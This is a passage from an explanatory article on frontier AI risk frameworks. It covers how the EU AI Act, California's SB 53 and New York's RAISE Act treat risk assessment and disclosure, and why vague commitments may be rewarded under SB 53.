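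But most of the gaps are unrelated to what is new about AI. It would be just as useful for a company building a bridge to state what it means by risk, how probable a harm it would accept and how far it trusts its evidence. Frequent revision makes these statements more important, because without a fixed reference point outsiders can't tell an improvement from a weaker commitment. Although the standards are a poor guide to testing a frontier model, they are useful for deciding what a company should record about the results.

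### What the law tests

Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. According to GovAI, those frameworks then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. A company can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, which requires it to send the AI Office its framework and its reports on individual models.

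EU law therefore formally covers the thoroughness of an assessment. An official could ask the coding agent's developer why it considered only one scenario, or why it trusted a trial of an older model. How demanding this is in practice depends on how the AI Office interprets the Code's open-ended terms. Outsiders may not be able to check, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

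California's law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers have to write, publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They also have to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. According to the Future of Life Institute, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

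SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for how well a developer must search for risks or how much evidence it needs, so a developer could comply by publishing a thin framework and following it.

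This gives developers an incentive to keep their commitments vague. Suppose one developer commits to 5,400 clean runs in realistic workspaces before it expands sales, and another writes that it "may conduct additional trials where appropriate". If each stops after 5,000 runs, the first may have violated its framework, while the second has done everything it said it would. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording for a risk that the law covers, although customers can learn much more from the first.
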